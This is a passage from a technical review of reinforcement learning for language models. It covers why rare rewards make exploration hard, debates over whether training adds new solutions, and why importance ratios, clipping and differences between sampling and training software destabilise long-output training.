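Ahmadian and colleagues' argument depends on the model having a strong starting point for the task, and unfamiliar text can weaken that starting point. When Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They also gave models a task, a partial plan and a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the message reported that an event had invalidated part of the plan than when it reported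 normal progress, though the difference was smaller in heavily fine-tuned models. Agents receive messages from the environment after every turn, so their range of likely outputs can widen repeatedly within one task. These tests covered only a single step, so they don't show what happens over a long task with unfamiliar tools.

A model can also put most of its probability on the wrong outputs. Suppose a new version of the household simulator accepts only commands such as "NAV:kitchen". A model that writes "walk to the kitchen" almost every time has very low entropy, and its effective number of outputs is close to one, but it almost never succeeds because it gives the accepted command very little probability.

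When Wang and colleagues applied DAPO to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B before continuing. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't guarantee a usable starting point, although the Qwen3 base models needed no such fine-tuning under the same training method.

Reinforcement learning seldom closes this kind of gap by promoting tokens that had very low probability in the base model. At the positions where Meng and colleagues found large changes, only about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did. Meng and colleagues point out that these rare promotions may still be important for the gains in reasoning. Akgül and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that takes less compute than reinforcement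 learning and has a similar limit. It learns from the contrast between the base model's successes and failures on the same problem, so it uses only problems that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

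## Why does longer output make rewarded answers harder to find?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model generates during training. Exploration therefore depends on p, the probability that a sampled output earns the reward. For a given p, a model needs about 1/p attempts on average to produce its first success, however many outputs are possible.

Longer outputs can still make p very small, because they often contain more choices that the model must get right. Suppose a task has k decisive steps and the model gets each one right with probability q. The probability of a fully correct output is then

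p = q^k

If the household agent must make 50 correct choices to cook a meal and gets each one right 90% of the time, it needs about 194 attempts on average to succeed once. With 200 choices, it needs about 1.4 billion.

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts for 10 steps | Attempts for 50 steps | Attempts for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 194 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 13 | 28,500 |
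| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Small gains in per-step accuracy greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. Training on easy tasks can therefore help a model earn its first reward on a hard task that shares steps with them.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the output. Reasoning models often check their work, which weakens the second assumption. If a model corrects half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and a 200-step task needs 28,500 attempts instead of 1.4 billion. The steps can also be dependent. For example, a model that gets every step right on half of its problems and always fails on the others succeeds in half of its attempts, however long the solutions are.

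An answer also usually has far fewer decisive steps than tokens, because most tokens have a probability close to 1. Extra length makes an answer harder to get right only if the extra tokens add chances to fail. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, gives an example in which answers to questions the model already solved kept getting longer as training continued. In a smaller model from the same study, raising the output limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely changed the reward.

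### Groups without a success

Rare rewards are a particular problem for GRPO, because when every output in a group fails, all their advantages are zero. If each output succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and a group has 16 outputs, the probability that all 16 fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, though a drift penalty may still change the model.

With q = 0.9, about 8% of groups contain at least one success on the 50-step task, compared with only about one group in 89 million on the 200-step task.

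An all-failed group doesn't change the model, so it doesn't destabilise training by itself, but it does reduce the number of comparisons behind each update. In a batch of 500 inputs with p = 0.01, only about 75 groups would contribute. In a group with one success, the successful output gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so a few lucky outputs largely determine the update.

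Larger groups of rollouts help only when p, the probability that a rollout succeeds, is not too small. At p = 0.01, a group needs 69 rollouts for a 50% chance of at least one success. *Ring-Zero* compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 on a model with 104 billion parameters and adopted 16. The model learned fastest per training step with groups of 32, but fastest per hour with groups of 8, because they took less computation.

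When all 16 outputs fail, subtracting the group's average reward removes the training signal. Plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for failure and no baseline would lower the probability of all 16. This would shift probability to other outputs without identifying which of them is correct.

### Coverage by the base model

Theoretical work describes the same difficulty in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives the outputs that training should find. Foster and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C, the largest ratio of an output's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. A small C means good coverage. If the best policy always generates one particular output, C is 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of generating that output. For the 200-step task with a single correct output, C is 1.4 billion.

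Their main lower bound concerns the number of outputs that an algorithm must sample. Up to constants, and for models with enough parameters, it is

samples ≥ min(C, exp(R/β))

where R is the maximum reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the base model. An algorithm can avoid the bound only by checking the reward of at least an eighth of all possible outputs, which is itself an exponential number. The second term is there because a strong drift penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is e^10, or about 22,000. With β = 0.01, it is about 10^43, so it offers little protection.

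The proof uses a problem with one good output, which the base model rarely generates. The algorithm isn't told which output is good. It can try parameter settings until one favours that output, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of parameters. It can also sample from the base model until the output appears, which takes about C tries.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many outputs but checks the reward of only those that differ enough from the ones it has already checked. The number of checks then doesn't depend on C, although the number of outputs it must generate still does. This would be useful where checks are expensive, for example because people have to make them.

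The saving relies on a known set of features from which the learner can predict the reward of outputs it hasn't tried. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a lower bound for a learner that has no such features and can only sample outputs and check them. If the learner has to work on every task with a coefficient of up to C, the number of reward checks must grow at least in proportion to C. With only C/40 checks, there is some task on which the learner has at most a one-in-four chance of seeing a success.

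*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) relates the number of reward checks needed to the size of the action space. If the base model produces the correct output with probability α, the number of checks grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model is no better than uniform guessing, α is 1/|V|^l, where |V| is the vocabulary size and l is the output length, so the worst case requires about |V|^l checks. A reward that shows after every token whether the text is still correct reduces this to about |V| × l.

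These results assume one correct output per input and a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. Simulations by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show the same contrast. When the correct output started with a probability near zero, training with one reward at the end left that probability near zero, while a reward after each token raised it. However, few real tasks have a checker that can judge every token.

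The number of samples needed to find a rewarded answer grows exponentially with the number of steps if the base model's accuracy per step stays below some fixed level as tasks get longer, but not if its per-step error rate falls fast enough. For example, a model with a per-step error rate of 10% on 10-step tasks and 0.5% on 200-step tasks succeeds about 35% of the time on both. The lower bounds prove that cases of exponential growth exist, but we need measurements to tell whether a particular pretrained model is in one.

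### Does training reach solutions that the base model misses?

If reinforcement learning finds only outputs that the base model already generates fairly often, it might make the model more reliable without adding new abilities. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 outputs is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

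*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and several others. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts.

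With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base models' advantage.

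*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examined which problems each model gained or lost the ability to solve, since an average score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. Most comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, but those for the OLMo model used 256.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
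| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

The ProRL result is especially relevant because ProRL's developers designed the recipe for prolonged training and reported that it reached new solutions. Wu and colleagues did find such cases with an earlier version of ProRL, which kept its advantage on three types of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts they tried. But the later version lost more than three problems for each one it gained.

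ProRL mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model's accuracy with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. The increase in single-attempt accuracy is a large practical gain even if training made no new problems solvable.

Two smaller results support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model, always choosing its most likely token, solved only after training. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. Verma reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

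None of these tests can show that a solution was impossible for the base model, because a language model gives every finite output some positive probability unless a filter removes it. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.04%, at the 95% confidence level. The dispute is therefore about how rare a solution can be before training fails to find it.

### Why the evidence conflicts

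Yao and colleagues propose that training first narrows and later widens the range of solutions. They derive that the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to

π(v) × (A(v) − Ā)

where π(v) is the token's probability, A(v) is its advantage and Ā is the average advantage under the current policy. The first factor means that training barely affects a token the model almost never samples, even if that token is the best one.

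Suppose the household agent starts its command with "walk" 90% of the time, "sit" 9.9% and "search" 0.1%, and these lead to food in 60%, 0% and 90% of cases. The average reward is 0.54, so the expected logit changes are about +0.053 for "walk", −0.054 for "sit" and +0.0004 for "search". "Search" is the best choice, but it loses probability because the logit of "walk" rises about 150 times as fast.

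Once "sit" has disappeared, the average reward is about 0.60. "Walk" now earns slightly less than average, so its probability starts to fall while that of "search" rises. Longer training could therefore recover the better option, but only with enough rollouts to sample "search" occasionally. An agent that samples it once in 1,000 attempts may never recover it. Yao and colleagues mainly analyse a single token, so their result shows that expansion can follow contraction, but not that it usually does in long outputs.

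*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem therefore can't noticeably raise pass@256. But it can concentrate probability on a few familiar solutions, which may reduce success on other problems.

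In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved. These results suggest that much of the fall in pass@256 comes from continuing to train on problems that the model has nearly mastered.

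Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, whereas training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines. There were no correct outputs to reward in the all-failed groups, so the gain must have come from penalising failures. Such groups can therefore be useful when the algorithm doesn't cancel their reward by subtracting the average.

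In *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Yao and colleagues propose the opposite order. The early rise may partly reflect learning to answer in the required format, since training started from a pretrained model without example answers. *Ring-Zero* interprets the rise as the discovery of abilities that were dormant after pretraining, but still describes the pretrained model's knowledge as a rigid upper bound.

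The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions the base model can already find. It also finds some solutions that the base model misses even in many attempts, but it often loses more solutions than it gains. These losses depend on the training recipe and don't establish a fixed limit on reinforcement learning. Most of the comparisons involve models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

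### Rewarding unusual outputs

Exploration bonuses give extra reward to outputs that the model rarely generates. Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, ProGRPO, in *Back to Basics: Revisiting Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. ProGRPO adjusts each output's advantage according to the model's confidence in that output, measured on roughly the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain. It reinforces correct answers that the model already favours less than correct answers that the model finds less likely.

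The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for models trained with eight rollouts per problem.

| Starting model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 23.6% | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@32 | 57.1% | 54.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@1 | 23.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@32 | 62.9% | 63.1% | 72.2% |

With the 7B model, GRPO lowered pass@32 below its starting level, while ProGRPO raised it by 11.4 points. This is good evidence that rewarding less likely answers can preserve variety without reducing accuracy. But ProGRPO leaves the advantages unchanged when every rollout in a group fails, so it can help a model keep several solutions it has already found but doesn't directly help it find the first one.

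Giving more weight to unlikely tokens can also make training less stable. *Ring-Zero* compared GRPO with DAPO and CISPO, two variants that strengthen the updates for these tokens. Both were faster than GRPO at reducing the share of groups in which every answer failed. CISPO learned fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO.

Foster and colleagues prove a theoretical limit on algorithms that explore only by sampling from models in the family they are training, including methods that add a bonus to the training objective. If a standard conjecture about computational hardness holds, no such algorithm can keep both the number of reward checks and the computing time manageable on every task. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering and reweighting samples from the base model during exploration. The proof concerns worst cases for a simple class of models, so it doesn't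 contradict the gains from ProGRPO.

### Starting with easier problems

A curriculum orders problems by difficulty so that the model practises on problems it sometimes solves. This could work because shorter tasks need far fewer attempts under the formula p = q^k. At q = 0.9, a 200-step task takes 1.4 billion attempts, but four separate 50-step tasks take about 776 in total. The saving requires a way to check each part and a model that can combine what it has learned.

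Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*. Their learner splits a long computation into short blocks, learns to solve each block, and joins the solutions. Because errors accumulate when it joins them, it first improves its accuracy on each block by taking a vote among several models. The base model then needs good coverage over only one block rather than the full sequence, which is an exponentially weaker requirement.

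The proof assumes a deterministic computation in which each state depends only on the previous state and the next input, and in which a program can check intermediate states. Modular arithmetic fits these conditions well, but writing a mathematical proof often doesn't, because a step that looks correct may not help reach the conclusion.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the difficulty of each problem by giving each model 256 attempts at it. A stronger model then wrote solutions for 20 problems near the limit of what the trained model could solve, and the trained model learned from these solutions before continuing with GRPO. The researchers kept enough solvable problems in the training set to avoid too many groups in which every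 attempt failed. They repeated the whole process three times.

Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of ordering the problems from that of the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model solves. The result therefore shows that a small amount of outside help can overcome rare rewards, but not that a curriculum alone can.

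### Starting from partial solutions

A reverse curriculum starts the model near the end of a correct solution and gradually moves the starting point toward the beginning. If the model receives the first 150 steps of a 200-step solution, only 50 remain, and at q = 0.9 it needs about 194 attempts to finish correctly instead of 1.4 billion. Once it can finish reliably from there, it can start at step 100. Cai and colleagues describe this approach but don't test it.

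Foster and colleagues' theory supports the general idea. Their token-level algorithm achieves its exponential saving partly by returning to earlier prefixes and exploring from them. This result is a theorem, not an improvement measured in a trained model.

Starting from partial solutions also requires a person, a stronger model or an earlier success to supply a correct beginning, so the method is hardest to use on problems that nobody has solved. Restarting is easy when the task consists only of text, because the model can continue from any saved prefix. For an agent, the developer must also restore the environment, because reloading earlier text doesn't undo actions such as eating food from the fridge.

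## Why do training updates become unstable as outputs get longer?

Longer outputs can make updates less reliable, even when a batch of rollouts contains enough successes. In on-policy training, the gradient's variance grows roughly in proportion to the output length l. In off-policy training, the exact correction for sampling from a different model is a product of l ratios, and its variance can grow exponentially with l. Neither effect depends directly on the number of possible outputs.

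### Noise in on-policy updates

The REINFORCE update for one output is its advantage A times a sum of l vectors, one per token:

g = A × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₗ), where sₜ = ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

After any prefix, sₜ averages to zero over the tokens the model could choose, because their probabilities add up to one. Earlier tokens therefore don't predict the direction of a later vector, so the vectors are uncorrelated. This means the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each token contributes a variance of v on average, the total is l × v, as in a random walk of l steps. The variance still grows roughly in proportion to l after the sum is multiplied by the advantage, provided the size of the advantage is unrelated to the size of the sum.

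In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked this prediction on a mathematics question. They generated 128 answers with Qwen2.5-7B and computed each answer's gradient for the attention weights in the model's last layer. The squared difference between each gradient and the average gradient grew in proportion to answer length.

Vocabulary size has little influence on v. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates each token's contribution from the model's probabilities. Averaged over the tokens the model could choose, this measure equals 1 − Σp², where p is each token's probability, so it never exceeds 1, whether the vocabulary has three tokens or 128,000. It is 0.48 for a 60:40 choice between "walk" and "go", and about 0.002 when one token has a probability of 0.999. An output with many near-certain tokens is therefore less noisy than an output of the same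 length with fewer of them.

Training stability depends on how large the noise is relative to the average gradient. If that average stays the same size, the relative noise for a group of G outputs of l tokens each is proportional to √(l/G). Increasing the output length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens would make the relative noise four times as large, and a developer would need 16 times as many outputs per update to compensate. Dividing every update by the output length doesn't help, because it shrinks the average gradient and the noise by the same factor.

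Length normalisation matters when outputs in the same group differ in length. GRPO divides each output's contribution by its own length, DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, and a variant called Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. For a group with one output of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, formulas from He and colleagues give DAPO and Dr. GRPO about five times as much relative noise as GRPO, because the long output dominates. The drawback of GRPO is that its updates shrink as outputs get longer during training.

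VL Norm keeps GRPO's relative weights but rescales them so they always add to the same total. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. With VL Norm added, it reached the same accuracy in 375 steps. The derivation treats every output, whatever its length, as an equally good estimate of the same gradient. He et al. acknowledge that long answers can carry more useful information, so they also allow a weaker adjustment for length.

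Li and colleagues connect this noise to training collapse. In their on-policy runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, the model improved for hundreds of steps, then the gradient norm surged and its AIME score fell. They address this by computing a separate baseline for each token position, giving more weight to the rewards of outputs that have accumulated more noise. Suppose one output in four succeeds and has accumulated three times as much noise as each of the others. GRPO's baseline is 0.25, while the weighted baseline is 0.5, so the noisy output's advantage before any rescaling drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

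The weighted baseline kept the gradient norm steady, and groups of 4 outputs performed as well as groups of 32. Because a baseline barely changes the average update, this is good evidence that noise contributes to collapse. Slight differences between the sampling and training software may also have contributed, since researchers often call training on-policy despite them.

Random errors in the reward add more noise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which a coin toss decides every reward. The average unclipped update is zero, but 99.2% of groups of eight outputs contain both rewards and so still change the model in a random direction. A checker that randomly reverses 10% of its results would be less harmful, because it would reduce the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by 20% without favouring any particular wrong answer. Neither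 figure depends on the number of possible outputs.

### Products of importance ratios

The exact correction for training a model π on samples from another model, μ, multiplies each output's update by the whole-output importance ratio:

W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₗ, where ρₜ is the importance ratio for token t

Each token's ratio averages 1 over the tokens that μ might generate, and so does W. The variance of W depends on its second moment, which is the average of W². Suppose the second moment of a token's ratio is c after every prefix. Averaging over the last token gives a factor of c, averaging over the token before it gives another, and so on back to the first:

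E[W²] = c^l, so the variance is c^l − 1

The tokens don't have to be independent, but c must be the same after every prefix. If c varies, using its largest value after any prefix makes c^l an upper bound. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Li and Liu, 2025) gives the bound in this form.

For example, suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. Its average is 1 and its second moment is (0.81 + 1.21)/2 = 1.01. Over 1,000 tokens, the second moment of the weight W is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A typical output gets a weight of about 0.007, while roughly one in 750 gets a weight above 100, so a few outputs determine the update. By a standard rule of thumb, 21,000 such outputs provide about as much information as one on-policy output.

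The growth is much slower when the two models are closer. If each ratio is 0.99 or 1.01, c is 1.0001, and the second moment of W is 1.1 after 1,000 tokens and 2.7 after 10,000. If the models are identical, the second moment is 1 at any length. The number of possible outputs, |V|^l, also grows exponentially with length, but its base is the vocabulary size, whereas c measures how much the two models differ.

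*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) traces concern about these products back to 2001. It caps the ratio, a method known as truncated importance sampling. A related method discards outputs whose ratio exceeds the cap. Both methods limit the variance but bias the update.

### The compromise in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO avoid this product by using a separate ratio for each token. In the example, each ratio stays at 0.9 or 1.1 however long the output is. However, as explained earlier, per-token ratios don't correct exactly for the whole output.

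*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) explains that per-token ratios weight tokens incorrectly when all tokens in an output share one advantage. Suppose two outputs are "walk to the kitchen" and "walk to the garage", and the current model has become much more likely to choose "kitchen". An exact correction would give more weight to every token in the first output. But the per-token ratios for "walk to the" are the same in both outputs, so those tokens get the same weight.

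The 2026 paper by Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limits how large the resulting error can be. If J is the average reward and L is the improvement that the per-token objective predicts, then

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 2ξ × l(l − 1) × D²

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest change in the next-token probabilities after any prefix, measured as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). The bound on the error grows with the square of the length. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a D of 0.001, the bound is 0.02 for 100 tokens but 2 for 1,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. PPO and GRPO therefore have a systematic error that more samples can't remove, in exchange for avoiding random error that can grow exponentially.

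Li and Liu consider this error tolerable when it comes only from parameter updates, because clipping can keep those updates small. They consider it dangerous when other differences between the two models add to it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* describes a random acceptance test for each token, intended to reduce the need for correction. Tokens that pass count as on-policy and get a ratio of 1, while the rest keep their original ratios.

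### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

GSPO, developed by Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one importance ratio for the whole output and clips the whole output at once. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the correction should apply to the whole output because the reward does. It also argues that a per-token ratio adds noise without correcting for the difference between models, because it relies on a single sample after each prefix. The second argument is weaker, because importance ratios can correct for this difference on average over a batch even if no prefix appears twice.

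GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, or equivalently the l-th root of the whole-output ratio, where l is the number of tokens. In the Qwen team's experiments, GSPO clipped outputs whose ratio fell more than 0.0003 below 1 or rose more than 0.0004 above it, compared with limits of 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. Because GSPO's limits apply to an average over tokens, the probability of the whole output can change by much more. A 1,000-token output reaches the upper limit when it becomes about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token output when it becomes about 55 times as likely.

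GRPO's token weights vary within an output, and they have no upper limit when the advantage is negative. Zheng and colleagues consider this uneven weighting a source of instability that accumulates over long outputs. GSPO gives every token in an unclipped output the same weight.

The Qwen team compared GSPO and GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, taking four update steps on each batch. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached a higher training reward and better scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO. The team interprets this as evidence that GRPO's per-token updates are noisy, though the counts are hard to compare because GSPO discards every token in a clipped output.

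The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts that the model used for the same output had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained normally only with Routing Replay, which makes the updated model use the experts that the older version chose. GSPO did not need Routing Replay. According to the Qwen team, this is because the probability of a whole output is more stable than the probabilities of its individual tokens.

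Other groups have found that GSPO is more stable than plain GRPO. In the mathematics training reported in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GRPO collapsed at step 120 with a best average score of 48.8, while GSPO lasted all 180 steps and reached 66.8. But *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSPO only delayed failure. In one run, GSPO's gradient norm became undefined after 1,200 steps.

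Developers still use GSPO. *Thomson* (2026) describes the continual training of large models with GSPO and two other precautions. The training system records each token's probability when the model generates it and limits how many model versions old a sample can be.

### When per-token ratios are good enough

In December 2025, the Qwen team set out the conditions under which the per-token objective works. As explained earlier, it approximates the whole-output objective when every token's ratio is close to 1. Zheng and colleagues divide that ratio into two factors:

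token ratio = software mismatch × staleness

Software mismatch is the older model's probability for the token in the training software, divided by the same model's probability for it in the sampling software. Staleness is the current model's probability for the token divided by the older model's, both computed in the training software. Each factor must stay close to 1.

The experiments tested this on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B model with 4,096 mathematics problems and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. They used 8-bit numbers for sampling and 16-bit numbers for training to create a large software mismatch. The first experiments were on-policy, so software mismatch was the only difference left to correct.

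| On-policy variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Per-token correction for software mismatch | Stable, with the best scores |
| The same, with each output's contribution divided by its length | Stable, with lower scores |
| No correction for software mismatch | Rapid collapse and a sharp fall in entropy |

The low scores with length normalisation are consistent with He and colleagues' finding that it reduces noise. GRPO's version also changes the relative weights of long and short outputs, so an update can be less noisy and still point in a worse direction.

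To study stale samples, Zheng and colleagues generated larger batches and took two, four or eight update steps on each. With two or four steps, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or Routing Replay. Replaying the experts that the older model chose in the training software worked best with two steps, but replaying the choices from the sampling software worked better with four or eight. All the stable runs, on-policy or off-policy, reached similar peak scores.

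All these runs used the same vocabulary and maximum output length, so the size of the action space can't explain why some collapsed and others didn't. Long outputs may still have made every run more prone to collapse.

### Why clipping treats rare and common tokens differently

A clipping limit of 0.2 in PPO lets a token's probability change by up to 20% of its original value. A token with a probability of 0.0001 can rise only to 0.00012 before PPO stops pushing it up, while a token with a probability of 0.99 can fall to about 0.79. The second change is about 10,000 times as large.

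Qi and colleagues argue in their trust-region paper that ratio clipping is unsuitable for large vocabularies, because a token's ratio doesn't show how much probability has moved. PPO clips a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, since its ratio is 100, even though only about 1% of the probability has moved. It doesn't clip a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, although 19% has moved. In a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, the average probability is about 0.00003, so most tokens have a low probability at any position. Vocabulary size can therefore affect training directly, regardless of the number of possible outputs.

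Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits how much the next-token distribution changes. It blocks an update when the change exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's probability further from its starting value. Calculating the change over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability:

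D ≈ |π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − μ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)|

This can miss a shift among the other tokens, but a version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well. *TROLL* (2025) had already replaced clipping with a limit on the KL divergence at each token. When an update exceeds it, TROLL finds the closest distribution within the limit.

Qi and colleagues tested which updates cause collapse by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a reliable algorithm should eventually train it to solve nearly all of them. They started with an unclipped algorithm that collapses, then blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in an output with a negative advantage. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, kept training stable. When they raised the threshold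 to 0.8, training collapsed again.

The experiment shows that a few large reductions in probability can ruin a run, but it doesn't show that DPPO's limit is better than PPO's. A fall of 0.5 or more at least halves a token's probability, so ordinary ratio clipping would block the same updates if it measured the ratio against the sampler's probabilities.

Other experiments provide better evidence for DPPO. When Qi and colleagues removed GRPO's clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster and training stayed stable. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower limit sped up early progress, but entropy then collapsed. In larger tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without Routing Replay did better on AIME problems than GRPO and CISPO did with it.

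Stability can also depend on which probabilities changes are measured from. Some training systems recalculate the older model's probabilities in the training software and measure changes from those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, a stable run collapsed. Zheng and colleagues also used recalculated probabilities for clipping, but their runs could remain stable with Routing Replay. They used a larger model and a different correction, so measuring from recalculated probabilities may increase the risk of collapse without always causing it.

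### Differences between sampling and training software

Training systems usually generate text with software designed for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that this makes nominally on-policy training off-policy, because the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

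The sampling software and the training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token on average, but for some tokens the difference is large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the sampling software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and line breaks. In the paper's training runs, the largest differences were close to 1 in log-probability, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

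The study isolated the effect of these differences with VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. It compared VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, which takes one update step per batch, so the samples were never stale. With vLLM, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. Only the sampling software differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can cause collapse.

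Recording the sampler's probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to nearly zero when the training software recalculated the older probabilities, and to about 0.4 when GRPO used the sampler's recorded ones. Using the recorded probabilities gives the probability ratio the right denominator, but the optimiser still improves the model as the training software computes it. In the first ten steps of a separate check, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

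Higher numerical precision is a simpler remedy. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, covers a wide range of values but in coarse steps. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in the older FP16 format. Qi and colleagues found that the whole-output mismatch grew with length under BF16 and was about 24 times smaller under FP16.

Training used the same 1,460 problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The table shows the highest training accuracy. Where there are two figures, they come from two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

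| Format and algorithm | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
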